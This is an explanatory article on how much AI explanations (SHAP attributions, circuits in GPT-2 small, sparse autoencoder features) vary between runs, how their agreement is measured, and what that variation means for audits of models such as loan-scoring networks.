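# How Much Explanations of AI Models Vary Between Runs, and What That Means for Audits

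## Explanations, reruns and audits

Explanation methods are programs that report which inputs, or which internal parts of an AI model, led to a given output. Lenders, healthcare providers and public bodies use them to justify decisions to the people affected and to show that a system follows the rules. Researchers use them to find out how large language models work. Many of these methods contain random steps, and all of them depend on choices by the analyst, so two explanations of an unchanged model can differ.

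*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant called Alice. A neural network trained on German Credit, a public dataset of loan applications, rejects her application with high confidence. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, ranks the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the length of the loan as the main reasons. A second run of SHAP on the same network and application ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest instead. The two lists have no reasons in common, although only the random sampling inside SHAP differed between the runs.

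Alice's case is extreme. For that kind of network on German Credit, the column that ranked first on average over five runs also ranked first in about 96–97% of the individual runs, so most applicants would see the same leading reason each time. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger credit-scoring dataset, the figure was 70%.

### Three kinds of explanation

SHAP produces feature attributions. Given a trained model and one case to explain, such as Alice's loan application, it assigns each column a number showing how far that column pushed the model towards refusing or granting the loan. For a photograph it assigns the numbers to pixels, and for a text to words. SHAP also needs a set of other people's applications, because a model cannot run with a column left blank. To estimate what Alice's savings contributed, SHAP swaps in other applicants' savings and records how the output changes. Users mostly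 look at the few highest-ranked columns.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, defines a circuit as a part of the model's graph of computations, made up of components and the connections that carry information between them, which jointly contribute to one behaviour. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) give a standard example in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". They analysed the model on a large set of such sentences with varying names, places and objects, and identified 26 of its 144 attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another, along with the connections between them. Some of the 26 detect that John appears twice, others steer attention away from John,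 and others copy the remaining name to the output.

The third kind of explanation comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained on a large store of a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it reads a text. The SAE learns a long list of directions and rewrites the activations as a sum of a few directions from that list. Each direction is called an SAE feature, and a language model usually writes a short description of it from the passages where it is active. In "feature attribution", "feature" instead means a column or pixel of the input.

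Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same activations of a small language model, changing only the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Both SAEs contained a feature that fires on percent signs. One SAE also had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in the other SAE was not a close match and responded to fragments of longer words. Overall, 42% of the features had a close match in the other SAE.

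### What can change between two explanations

Five things can differ between one explanation and the next, and a disagreement means something different in each case.

| What changes | Example | What the comparison asks |
|---|---|---|
| The method's own random draws | SHAP samples other applicants afresh; SAE training starts from a new seed | Does the method give one answer for this model? |
| The sample of inputs | A circuit search runs on a new batch of sentences | Does the finding hold for the behaviour in general, or only for the sentences used? |
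| The single input explained | Alice asks for ten euros less | Do nearly identical cases get similar reasons? |
| The analyst's settings | Another metric, cut-off or way of switching components off | Would another reasonable choice have led elsewhere? |
| The trained model | The lender retrains on the same data with a new seed | Does the explanation belong to this model, or to any model that does the job as well? |

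When only the explanation method's random draws change, any disagreement between explanations comes from the method, since the model and the case are the same. This includes disagreement between SAEs trained with different seeds, because training a second SAE doesn't change the language model under study. Retraining the lender's own model with a new seed, however, may produce another of many near-optimal models, which predict about equally well but reach their predictions differently. The two explanations may then differ because the models do. Rerunning the whole pipeline mixes the two effects, so Hwang and colleagues vary the model's seed and SHAP's seed separately.

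Drawing a new sample of inputs is more like taking a second opinion poll. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, since the analyst wants each connection's average importance over all sentences of a certain type but has only a finite batch. Part of the spread between batches is real, because a given connection matters more for some sentences than for others, and a different batch shifts the average. When they computed the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each input, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the mean.

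Changes to the single input are the hardest case to interpret, because the explanation may be right to change. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, point out that two neighbouring cases can lie close to different decision boundaries. One applicant may narrowly miss a loan because of income, while a nearly identical applicant misses it because of debt. The two should then get different explanations, and a method that gave both the same one would hide part of how the model decides.

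Changing the settings of an analysis can change what it measures as well as its result. To test whether a head matters, an analyst switches it off, which can be done in several ways. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced it with the head's average output on sentences containing three unrelated names. That average keeps the grammar of the sentence but removes the information about who appears twice. Another analyst could justify a different replacement, which would measure the effect of removing different information. A specification is one complete set of such choices (method, metric, threshold, prompts, seed).

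### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how far an explanation stays the same under a specified change that should not matter to the claim being made. The change needs to be specified because published definitions differ. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures stability by running one method ten times on one case. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) uses the word to mean that similar cases get similar explanations. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) likewise uses "stability" only for small changes to the input, and uses "robustness" for changes to the model, the data or the method's parameters. A supplier could therefore truthfully call a product stable in one sense even if it fails badly in another.

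Barez and colleagues score an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model actually computes, separately from its stability. They are scored separately because an explanation can be stable without being faithful. For example, a program could print "income, loan amount, employment" for every applicant without using the model at all. Its output would stay the same with new seeds, new samples, edited applications and retrained models, but it would give no information about why the model refused anyone. Laugel and colleagues observe that such a program would get a perfect score on a common stability measure, however wrong its answer.

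Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, reach the same result by asking which explanation minimises sensitivity to small input changes. The answer is a "vacuous constant explanation". They therefore measure fidelity with a second quantity. Take an input x, a model f and attribution scores Φ, and subtract a random change I from the input. The scores predict that the output will move by I·Φ, while it really moves by f(x) − f(x − I). Infidelity is the average squared gap:

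E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

If an explanation always scores every column zero, the first term is zero and the infidelity equals the average squared change in the output, none of which the explanation accounts for. But greater stability doesn't always reduce fidelity. Moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs improved both in most of the experiments.

Explanation methods in actual use can also give stable results that differ from their target. One variant of SHAP uses K-Means clustering to condense the comparison applicants into a few representative profiles, and its results then barely change between runs. Hwang and colleagues compared those results with a calculation using the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three columns differed by more than the study's baseline for mildly shuffled rankings in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6%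 with ordinary random sampling. This difference may not count as error, since condensing the comparison group changes what SHAP estimates, but a user who saw only the agreement between runs could not detect it.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* calls stability a prerequisite for faithfulness. This is doubtful for similar inputs, because nearly identical inputs can lie near different decision boundaries and so have different correct explanations. But it does hold for reruns on one model and one case. If two runs estimate the same correct scores and land a distance D apart, at least one of them must be D/2 or more from the correct scores. Disagreement therefore guarantees a minimum error in at least one run, but agreement doesn't limit the error, since both runs may share a bias.

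### Noise and non-uniqueness

That argument assumes that one correct set of scores exists. This is true of SHAP, which defines exactly one score per column once the analyst has fixed the model, the case and the population of applicants for comparison. Differences between runs are noise, and more computation removes them. German Credit as used here has 16 columns, so there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of columns kept and replaced. Hwang and colleagues allowed SHAP up to 1,024 combinations and 100 comparison applicants, which are realistic limits. Using every combination and all 790 applicants in the training data would take about 52 million evaluations of the model, which is a lot for one loan, but Alice would get the same list every time.

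Non-uniqueness does not go away like this, because several explanations fit equally well and no amount of data or computing picks one of them. Two surveyors can describe the same field exactly, one measuring north and east and the other along the two diagonals, and their figures will not match. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found something close to this when they trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations with different seeds. Features that almost never reappeared individually still lay together in a region of activation space that recurred across seeds. The runs had largely found the same region but described it along different axes. In artificial data with known true features of this kind, SAEs also recovered the region but missed the individual features.

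Analysts with perfect measurements could similarly disagree about which heads belong in a circuit. GPT-2 small contains backup heads that normally do not move the name to the output, but Wang and colleagues saw them do so after the usual heads were turned off. Whether these heads belong in the circuit depends on whether a circuit should include only the parts the model normally uses, or also the parts it can fall back on.

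Explanations can disagree because of noise or non-uniqueness, and the disagreement alone is not enough to tell which. Méloux and colleagues stress that large variation between circuits is consistent with non-uniqueness but does not prove it, since some of the variation may come from small samples or from approximations that could improve. A practical check is to add data and computing and see whether the disagreement shrinks. The SAE evidence looks mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while larger SAEs reduced it. They attribute the differences between seeds to the training problem itself, which has many local optima where a run can settle.

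Averaging explanations over runs reduces noise. But when several different explanations fit the model equally well, their average may not fit it at all, so it is safer to report what they have in common.

### What an audit needs

Auditors in other fields already expect their work to be repeatable. One purpose of the principles in ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, is that independent auditors should "reach similar conclusions in similar situations", according to Packt's summary of the 2018 edition, *Seven principles of auditing*. ISO published the current edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems*, in May 2026. The guideline deals with how organisations run themselves, but the same expectation seems a reasonable minimum for audits of neural networks. A second competent auditor with the same access to the model, data and documentation should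 reach a compatible finding.

Explanations from different runs can be compatible without being identical. They only need to support the same audit claim, which is the sentence an auditor would write based on the explanation. Suppose the first auditor writes that the size and length of the loan were the main reasons Alice was refused. A colleague who reruns SHAP sees her savings and checking account ranked highest and cannot confirm the claim. But both runs would have supported a claim that no demographic column was among the top three reasons.

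Claims that a model lacks a feature need particular care when they are based on SAEs. Some researchers hope to list all the features in a model and so check, for example, that it will never lie. An auditor who found no deception feature in one SAE and reported that the model has none would be relying on a single seed. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, 58% of the features found under one seed had no close match under the other, so a rerun with a different seed could well find a deception feature that the first SAE lacked.

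The second auditor will have the same model and the same application from Alice, but different seeds, probably different test sentences and perhaps different settings. A finding about one decision by one model therefore has to hold under new seeds, new test sentences and reasonable changes of settings, but it need not hold after retraining. A claim about applicants like Alice must also hold for applications nearly identical to hers, and an approval meant to remain valid after the lender's next scheduled retraining must also hold for the retrained model.

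## Measuring whether two explanations agree

A second auditor has to measure numerically how closely two explanations agree before saying that a rerun supports the first auditor's explanation. Researchers use different measures for scores, lists, circuits and SAE features, and two measures can give opposite impressions of the same pair of explanations.

### Scores, lists and image maps

The simplest measure for SHAP is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two sets of scores φ and φ′ over d columns:

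D = √[(φ₁ − φ′₁)² + … + (φ_d − φ′_d)²]

Suppose one run scores Alice's savings at 0.10, her credit amount at 0.09 and the loan length at 0.02, and a second run gives 0.09, 0.10 and 0.02. The distance between them is only 0.014, yet the main reason for the refusal has changed from savings to credit amount. A third run with 0.20, 0.09 and 0.02 is seven times as far from the first but ranks the columns in the same order.

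This happens with real data too. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, Hwang and colleagues compared the Euclidean distances between runs with a baseline that spreads a fixed total score over the columns at random. The share of run pairs that were further apart than the baseline rounded to 0%. Yet for one neural network, the top-ranked column differed in 42.9% of pairs.

The Jaccard index compares only which columns reach the top k:

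J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two top-3 lists score 1 if they share all three columns, 0.5 if they share two, 0.2 if they share one, and 0 if they share none, as in Alice's case. Order within the list doesn't matter, so a list and its reverse score 1. The index drops from 1 to 0.5 when the third- and fourth-ranked columns swap places, even if their scores were almost equal.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) takes account of order by comparing the lists at every depth, with more weight near the top. Let A_ℓ be the number of columns that appear in the first ℓ places of both lists, divided by ℓ. For full rankings of d columns, Hwang and colleagues use

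RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + … + p^(d−1)A_d) + p^d, with p = 1 − 1/d

With four columns, swapping the first two gives 0.75, while swapping the last two gives 0.95. Reversing the whole list still gives 0.52, because both lists contain the same four columns and so match once all four are compared. This is the lowest possible score with four columns, although it looks like moderate agreement.

As Hwang and colleagues compute them, both list measures rank columns by the size of their scores, regardless of sign. If savings pushed towards refusal in one run and equally hard towards approval in the next, the rankings would not change, but the Euclidean distance would be large.

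For scores over pixels, a common choice is structural similarity (SSIM), which engineers developed to compare a degraded image with the original. The calculation slides a small window over both maps and, at each position, computes

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean within the window, σ² is the variance, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the maps. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical maps. If a window holds the values 0, 0, 1, 1 in one map and 0, 1, 1, 1 in the other, it scores about 0.53.

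Windows that are blank in both maps score 1. Two maps that are blank over the same 90% of the image and score 0 everywhere else therefore average 0.9, even though they highlight different things. Small shifts can instead make the score too low. For example, the stripes 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 0, 1, 0 score about −1, although most viewers would call them the same pattern.

### Circuits and audit claims

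For circuits, the Jaccard index compares sets of edges. If a 200-edge circuit lies wholly inside a 400-edge circuit, the index is 0.5. Two 300-edge circuits that share 200 edges also score 0.5, although neither contains the other. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) therefore add a directed measure, containment, which is the share of one circuit's edges that also appear in the other. They searched for the circuit that copies a word from earlier in a sequence, using common words in some searches and rarer words in others. The rare-word circuits contained a larger share of the common-word circuits' edges than the common-word circuits did of theirs, which the Jaccard index alone would not show.

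Edge overlap also says nothing about whether two circuits behave alike. One way to find out is to run each circuit alone on the same sentences and record where it answers correctly. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two circuits that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of sentences even if their errors are unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the circuits are right on fractions p and q of the sentences and agree on a fraction p_a,

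κ = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

Agreement on 82% of sentences then gives a kappa of 0, and agreement on 91% gives 0.5. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran circuit searches on GPT-2 small under thousands of specifications and found that pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.015. The circuits had about the same accuracy, but they were right on the same sentences hardly more often than expected by chance.

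When both circuits are nearly always right, a low kappa is weaker evidence that they disagree. Suppose each gets one of 100 sentences wrong, but not the same one. They agree on 98 of the 100, yet kappa is about −0.01. Reporting raw agreement and both accuracies alongside kappa is safer. Kappa also can't show whether two circuits that get the same sentences right do so in the same way.

An auditor may care less about the circuits than about the audit claims that rest on them. If N specifications produce audit claims, and n_c of them produce claim c, the flip rate is the probability that two specifications picked at random lead to different claims:

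F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The modal share is the largest n_c divided by N. Suppose ten specifications place a behaviour in a model's early layers six times, in its late layers three times and in its middle layers once. The modal share is 0.6, and the flip rate is F = 1 − (30 + 6 + 0)/90 = 0.6. If the four specifications that didn't choose the early layers had each made a different claim, the modal share would still be 0.6, but the flip rate would be 0.67.

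Mahale points out that with k possible claims and many specifications, the flip rate cannot exceed about 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two claims and 0.89 for nine. A flip rate of 0.45 is therefore close to the worst possible result with two claims, but about half the maximum with nine.

The flip rate also depends on how claims are worded. Merging "late layers" and "middle layers" into "not early layers" would lower the example's flip rate from 0.6 to 0.53 without changing any circuits. Mahale dealt with this by finalizing the code that turns circuits into claims before the main runs began. The choice of specifications is harder to settle, since an analyst could raise the modal share by adding many near-copies of a specification that gives the favoured claim.

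### Matching SAE features

Comparing SAEs takes an extra step. Their features are in arbitrary order, so a researcher has to work out which features correspond before counting the ones two SAEs share. In the experiment by Paulo and Belrose, for example, feature 1,817 of one SAE and feature 66 of the other both respond to adverbs such as "often".

The usual guide is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions u and v:

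cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25 = 0.96. Each feature has an encoder direction and a decoder direction. The encoder direction determines how strongly the feature responds to an activation, and the SAE adds the decoder direction to its reconstruction when the feature is active. The two adverb features have a cosine of 0.97, and the two percent-sign features have a cosine of 0.75.

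Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each feature with the most similar one in the other SAE, even if another feature has already taken it. One-to-one matching uses each feature once and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity, which a procedure called the Hungarian algorithm finds efficiently. The results can differ even with two features per SAE:

| Cosine similarity | Feature B1 | Feature B2 |
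|---|---|---|
| Feature A1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Feature A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Nearest-neighbour matching assigns both A1 and A2 to B1, with an average cosine of 0.85. One-to-one matching pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, with an average cosine of 0.6. In practice, the choice has made little difference. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two methods' sets of matched features had a Jaccard index of 0.978.

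Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the average after one-to-one matching as a standard score, the mean correlation coefficient. For two SAEs with n features each,

MCC = (1/n) × the largest possible sum of |cos(aᵢ, bⱼ)| over one-to-one pairings

A score of 0.5 could mean that every pair has a similarity of 0.5, or that half the features match perfectly and the rest not at all. The formula also ignores the sign of the cosine, which is questionable for SAEs. SAE feature activations are never negative, so two features with opposite directions change the reconstruction in opposite ways, but the score treats them as identical. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAEs.

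Many studies instead count the features whose match has a cosine of at least 0.7. Paulo and Belrose had some grounds for a cut-off, since their cosines fell into a high group and a low group. The figure has since become a convention, but studies apply it differently. Gerasimov and colleagues require 0.7 for the decoder direction only. Paulo and Belrose require it for both the encoder and decoder directions, which must also give the same match. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) requires a decoder cosine above 0.7 and a correlation of at least 0.7 between the features' activations. A finding that half the features are shared therefore means something different under each rule.

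Whether a match at 0.7 is good enough depends on its use. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) tested whether matched features are interchangeable in models that process images. Li removed a feature from the model's activations, separately did the same with its match from another seed's SAE, and compared how the two removals changed the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. At one layer, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though both their cosines exceeded 0.7.

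Part of the reason is that features can point the same way but respond to different parts of an image. Li measures the mismatch at the layer itself as

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With c = 0.9, ρ = 0.7 and r = 1, the mismatch is 0.74, far above 0.25. Even if two features always fire together, a decoder cosine of 0.7 leaves a mismatch of at least 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Getting down to 0.25 takes a cosine of about 0.87. The 0.7 rule may be good enough for saying that two features are related, but an auditor who wants to remove a feature and get the same effect under another seed needs a stricter one.

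Matching features by direction seems adequate for comparing whole methods. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched features by which images activated them instead, and the methods ranked in the same order for consistency.

### Agreement by chance

Two explanations drawn at random will sometimes agree, and how often depends on how many items there are to choose from. Take two random top-3 lists from 8 columns. Once the first list is fixed, there are 56 possible second lists: 10 share no column with it, 30 share one, 15 share two and 1 shares all three. The expected Jaccard index is

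(10 × 0 + 30 × 0.2 + 15 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 56 ≈ 0.26

GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges in Mahale's analysis. Two random circuits of 200 edges each would share an average of 200 × 200 / 32,491 ≈ 1.2 edges, out of about 399 in their union, which gives a Jaccard index of about 0.003. In general, the average index for two random sets of k items out of E is roughly k/(2E − k), though this formula slightly underestimates it for short lists.

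| What is drawn at random | Expected Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Top 3 of 8 columns | 0.26 |
| Top 3 of 16 columns | 0.12 |
| 200 of 32,491 edges | 0.003 |
| 10,000 of 32,491 edges | 0.18 |

An index of 0.25 is no better than chance for top-3 lists from 8 columns. For two 200-edge circuits, the same index means they share 80 edges, compared with about one by chance. Averages that mix small and large circuits are hard to interpret for the same reason.

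Some measures build the correction in. Kuncheva's index, which *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) lists among the most widely accepted, compares two lists of k items from t that have o items in common:

(o·t − k²) / [k(t − k)]

Kuncheva's index has an expected value of 0 for random lists. Two top-3 lists with one column in common have a Jaccard index of 0.2 however many columns the dataset has, but their Kuncheva's index is −0.07 with 8 columns and 0.18 with 16.

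Explanations can overlap far more than uniform random draws would and still differ widely. The circuits in Mahale's study overlapped about 45 times as much as random 200-edge circuits, yet their mean Jaccard index was only 0.14. Hwang and colleagues used a stricter test for SHAP, comparing runs with mildly shuffled copies of one ranking. For judging whether two conditions yield different circuits, a better baseline is the overlap between repeated searches under one condition. In the largest model that Makou and colleagues studied, circuits from different word-frequency groups had a mean index of 0.366, but repeated searches within a group reached only 0.385, so the low index alone does not show that the groups have different circuits.

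Chance hardly affects the number of SAE features that match with a cosine above 0.7. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the probability of a random direction reaching a given cosine falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. GPT-2 small's activations have 768 dimensions, so two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Average scores need a baseline, because the best match among 32,768 random candidates would have a cosine of about 0.15. *PhysSAE* (2026) gets a baseline by matching two random sets of directions of the same size.

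That calculation assumes that directions are spread evenly around zero, but real activations are often off-centre. Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) grouped a small language model's activations into clusters and found an average cosine similarity of 0.362 between the cluster centres. Subtracting the mean activation first reduced it to 0.002. Without this step, features close to the mean can appear similar even when they respond to different things.

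Baselines matter most when researchers compare whole regions of activation space instead of single features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores two regions by the average squared cosine of the angles between them. In GPT-2, regions from different seeds scored 0.683, but random regions of the same size would score 0.592 because they fill so much of the space. In the larger model Pythia-6.9B, regions from different seeds scored only 0.274, but this is a much stronger sign of agreement because the score expected by chance was 0.029.

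## Rerunning a feature attribution on the same model

The simplest stability test for a feature attribution is to run the method twice on the same model and input, so that only the method's random draws differ. SHAP randomly samples both the combinations of columns to try and the other applicants whose values it swaps in.

### Where SHAP samples

Both kinds of draw follow from the definition of the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the columns in S keep Alice's values and the rest take other applicants' values. With d columns, the score for column i is

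φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out column i. This is the same as adding the columns one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when column i joins.

Suppose a model uses only savings and credit amount, and predicts a 0.30 risk of default for the average applicant. Alice's savings alone raise this to 0.50, her credit amount alone raises it to 0.40, and the two together raise it to 0.90. Savings add 0.20 when added first and 0.50 when added second, so their score is the average, 0.35. The same calculation gives credit amount a score of 0.25. The two scores add up to 0.60, the difference between Alice's risk and the average applicant's.

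Each extra column doubles the number of combinations, so 30 columns have over a billion. Kernel SHAP, a common version of the method, therefore runs the model on a random sample of combinations and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The weights ensure that the coefficients would equal the Shapley values if the sample included every combination. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) proves for a slightly modified version that the variance of the scores falls in proportion to 1/n for n sampled combinations, so halving the typical error takes four times as many combinations. In 250 runs of the original version on one census-income prediction, almost all the error was variance rather than bias.

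With few columns, this source of noise disappears. *RelShap* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP simply works through every combination when its budget allows.

The second source of variation is the background, the set of applicants whose values are swapped in. For a linear model, a column's score is its weight times the difference between Alice's value and the background average. If the background is 100 randomly chosen rows, that average has a standard error of one tenth of the column's standard deviation, so drawing a new background shifts the score.

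A different background can also change what SHAP is estimating. Suppose Alice has €500 in savings, the average applicant has €1,500 and the average refused applicant has €300. Her savings count against her when the background is all applicants, but in her favour when it is refused applicants. Both scores can be exact, so more computation won't reconcile them. Two random samples from the same population differ because of noise, whereas two auditors who choose different comparison groups are asking different questions. An audit claim based on SHAP should therefore name the comparison group.

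### How often the reasons change

Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on four datasets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit, a diabetes dataset, and ACS Income, which covers 45,960 people in Virginia. On each, they trained decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. For each test case, they ran SHAP with five seeds, each drawing 100 new background rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Kernel SHAP's budget covered every combination of columns except on German Credit, so on the other three datasets any disagreement came from the choice of background rows alone.

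The table gives results for the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Dataset | Columns | Training rows | Cases where the top column changed at least once in five runs | Pairs of runs with different top columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 16 | 790 | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 313 | 11.4% | 5.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 36,000 | 67.7% | 42.9% |

Longer lists of top columns were less stable on German Credit. On average across four ways of choosing the background, the top two columns differed in 14.3% of pairs, the top three in 25.9% and the top five in 45.7%. On Give Me Some Credit, the top three differed in 49% of pairs with random backgrounds.

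Hwang and colleagues reported these last figures as the share of pairs that disagreed more than a baseline. The baseline for rankings is a Mallows model, which starts from one ranking and multiplies the probability of each reordering by q for every pair of columns out of order. They tried q = 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 and used the lowest disagreement as the threshold. For top-3 lists on German Credit, the threshold was a Jaccard distance (one minus the Jaccard index) of 0.298. Replacing one column gives a distance of 0.5, so any change in which columns make the top three exceeds the threshold. The percentages are best read as how often those columns changed at all, including when the third and fourth were nearly tied.

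The baseline for scores is much harder to exceed. It divides a fixed total of 0.4 among the columns at random, following a Dirichlet distribution, and the top third of the columns receive 60–80% of it on average. With the study's settings, two such random explanations of a German Credit case would typically be 0.13 to 0.22 apart. For the neural networks, with at least 100 background rows, no more than about 0.2% of pairs on any dataset were further apart than the lower end of the corresponding range.

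Alice's application shows how such small changes in the scores can reorder the columns. The FT-Transformer put her probability of being a bad credit risk at 0.94, and five runs of SHAP gave these results:

| Column | Median score | Range of scores | Range of ranks | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028–0.065 | 1–4 | 3 of 5 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025–0.065 | 1–5 | 3 of 5 |
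| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018–0.088 | 1–6 | 3 of 5 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005–0.047 | 3–11 | 3 of 5 |
| Loan length | 0.020 | 0.015–0.070 | 2–5 | 2 of 5 |
| Existing credit lines | 0.004 | 0.004–0.084 | 2–11 | 1 of 5 |

The top four medians are within 0.017 of each other, but each column's score varied by at least 0.037 between runs. No two of the five runs had the same top-three list, and one pair of lists had no columns in common. No column made the top three in four or more runs, whereas three columns did for the median German Credit applicant.

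Alice's case also shows that a confident prediction can have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability above 0.9 or below 0.1 with those between 0.4 and 0.6. SHAP scores generally changed more for the uncertain group, but rankings changed in both. On Give Me Some Credit, the rankings for several types of model were at least as unstable for confident predictions as for uncertain ones. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that SHAP scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the background average. Only 6.7% of borrowers in that dataset ran into serious payment trouble, so a confident prediction of no trouble is close to the average, and its SHAP scores add up to only a small total.

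To compare noise in SHAP with differences between models, Hwang and colleagues also retrained each model with new seeds while keeping SHAP's seed fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than rerunning SHAP did on German Credit and Diabetes, but rerunning SHAP changed them more on ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit. The last two datasets have about 36,000 training rows each, while the first two have fewer than 800. With more training data, retrained models may differ less, while SHAP's 100 background rows remain a rough sample of the population. The four datasets differ in many other ways, so size may not be the cause, but explanations can be unstable even when the training set is large.

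Attributions can vary more between runs on datasets with many columns. On a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 columns, the top three columns differed in 78–84% of pairs of runs, and the top column differed in 34–38%. SHAP sampled both backgrounds and combinations of columns, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

### Larger and better-chosen backgrounds

If the noise comes from a small background, a larger one should reduce it. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, using a neural network that predicts deaths in intensive care. They tried sizes from 100 rows, the number suggested in SHAP's documentation, to 1,000. They drew 100 backgrounds of each size and ranked the variables by their total absolute scores over all 13,476 patients in the test group. Increasing the background from 100 rows to 1,000 cut the variance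 of the scores for age from 153 to 11.

The rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues split each ranking into quarters and compared which variables fell into each. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.868 to 0.924. The index was lowest in the second quarter, where it rose from 0.787 to 0.855, and highest in the bottom quarter. A stricter score, based on whether neighbouring variables kept their order, rose from 0.432 to 0.644. These rankings are for the whole model and average over thousands of patients, so the explanation of a single case may well be less stable.

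For single cases on Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49% with 100 background rows to 19% with 1,600. This took about 16 times as much computation, which grows in proportion to the number of rows. On Diabetes, using the whole training set as the background removed almost all disagreement. On German Credit, using all 790 rows removed the noise from sampling the background, but 9–13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks because SHAP was still sampling combinations of columns.

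Choosing the rows more carefully might achieve the same with fewer rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (2024) proposes kernel thinning, which selects rows distributed much like the full data, and reports more accurate explanations with less variance. In the reruns by Hwang and colleagues, the benefit was uneven. For the FT-Transformer, the share of pairs with different top columns fell from 42.9% to 32.0% on Give Me Some Credit. It rose from 4.4% to 4.9% on German Credit and from 5.9% to 7.3% on Diabetes.

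K-Means backgrounds give much steadier results, but these can differ from the full-data calculation. Kernel SHAP weights each typical profile by the number of applicants it represents, but the profile leaves out the variation among them, which matters when the model is not linear. Suppose a model refuses anyone with less than €1,000 in savings, and a group contains one applicant with €200 and another with €2,200. The model refuses half the group, but it would accept the average profile, which has €1,200. Rerunning K-Means on the same data gives nearly the same profiles, so it repeats the error. This may be why the decision tree's top three features on Give Me Some Credit so often differed from those in the full-data calculation.

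Changes to how SHAP samples combinations need the same scrutiny. Covert and Lee recommend evaluating each sampled combination together with its complement, the columns it leaves out. In their experiments, this reduced the variance for the same number of model evaluations, and it still estimates Shapley values. The method in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) instead estimates a semivalue, which can give combinations of a given size more or less weight than the Shapley value does. The two agree when columns contribute independently but can differ when columns interact. In the example with two columns, giving 60% of the weight to joining first would reduce the score for savings from 0.35 to 0.32, however many samples the analyst took.

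Saving the seed and the background rows is the easiest way to get the same list of feature attributions twice. An auditor needs both to reproduce a supplier's result exactly, but reusing them does not reduce the error in that result.

### Intervals and tests for rankings

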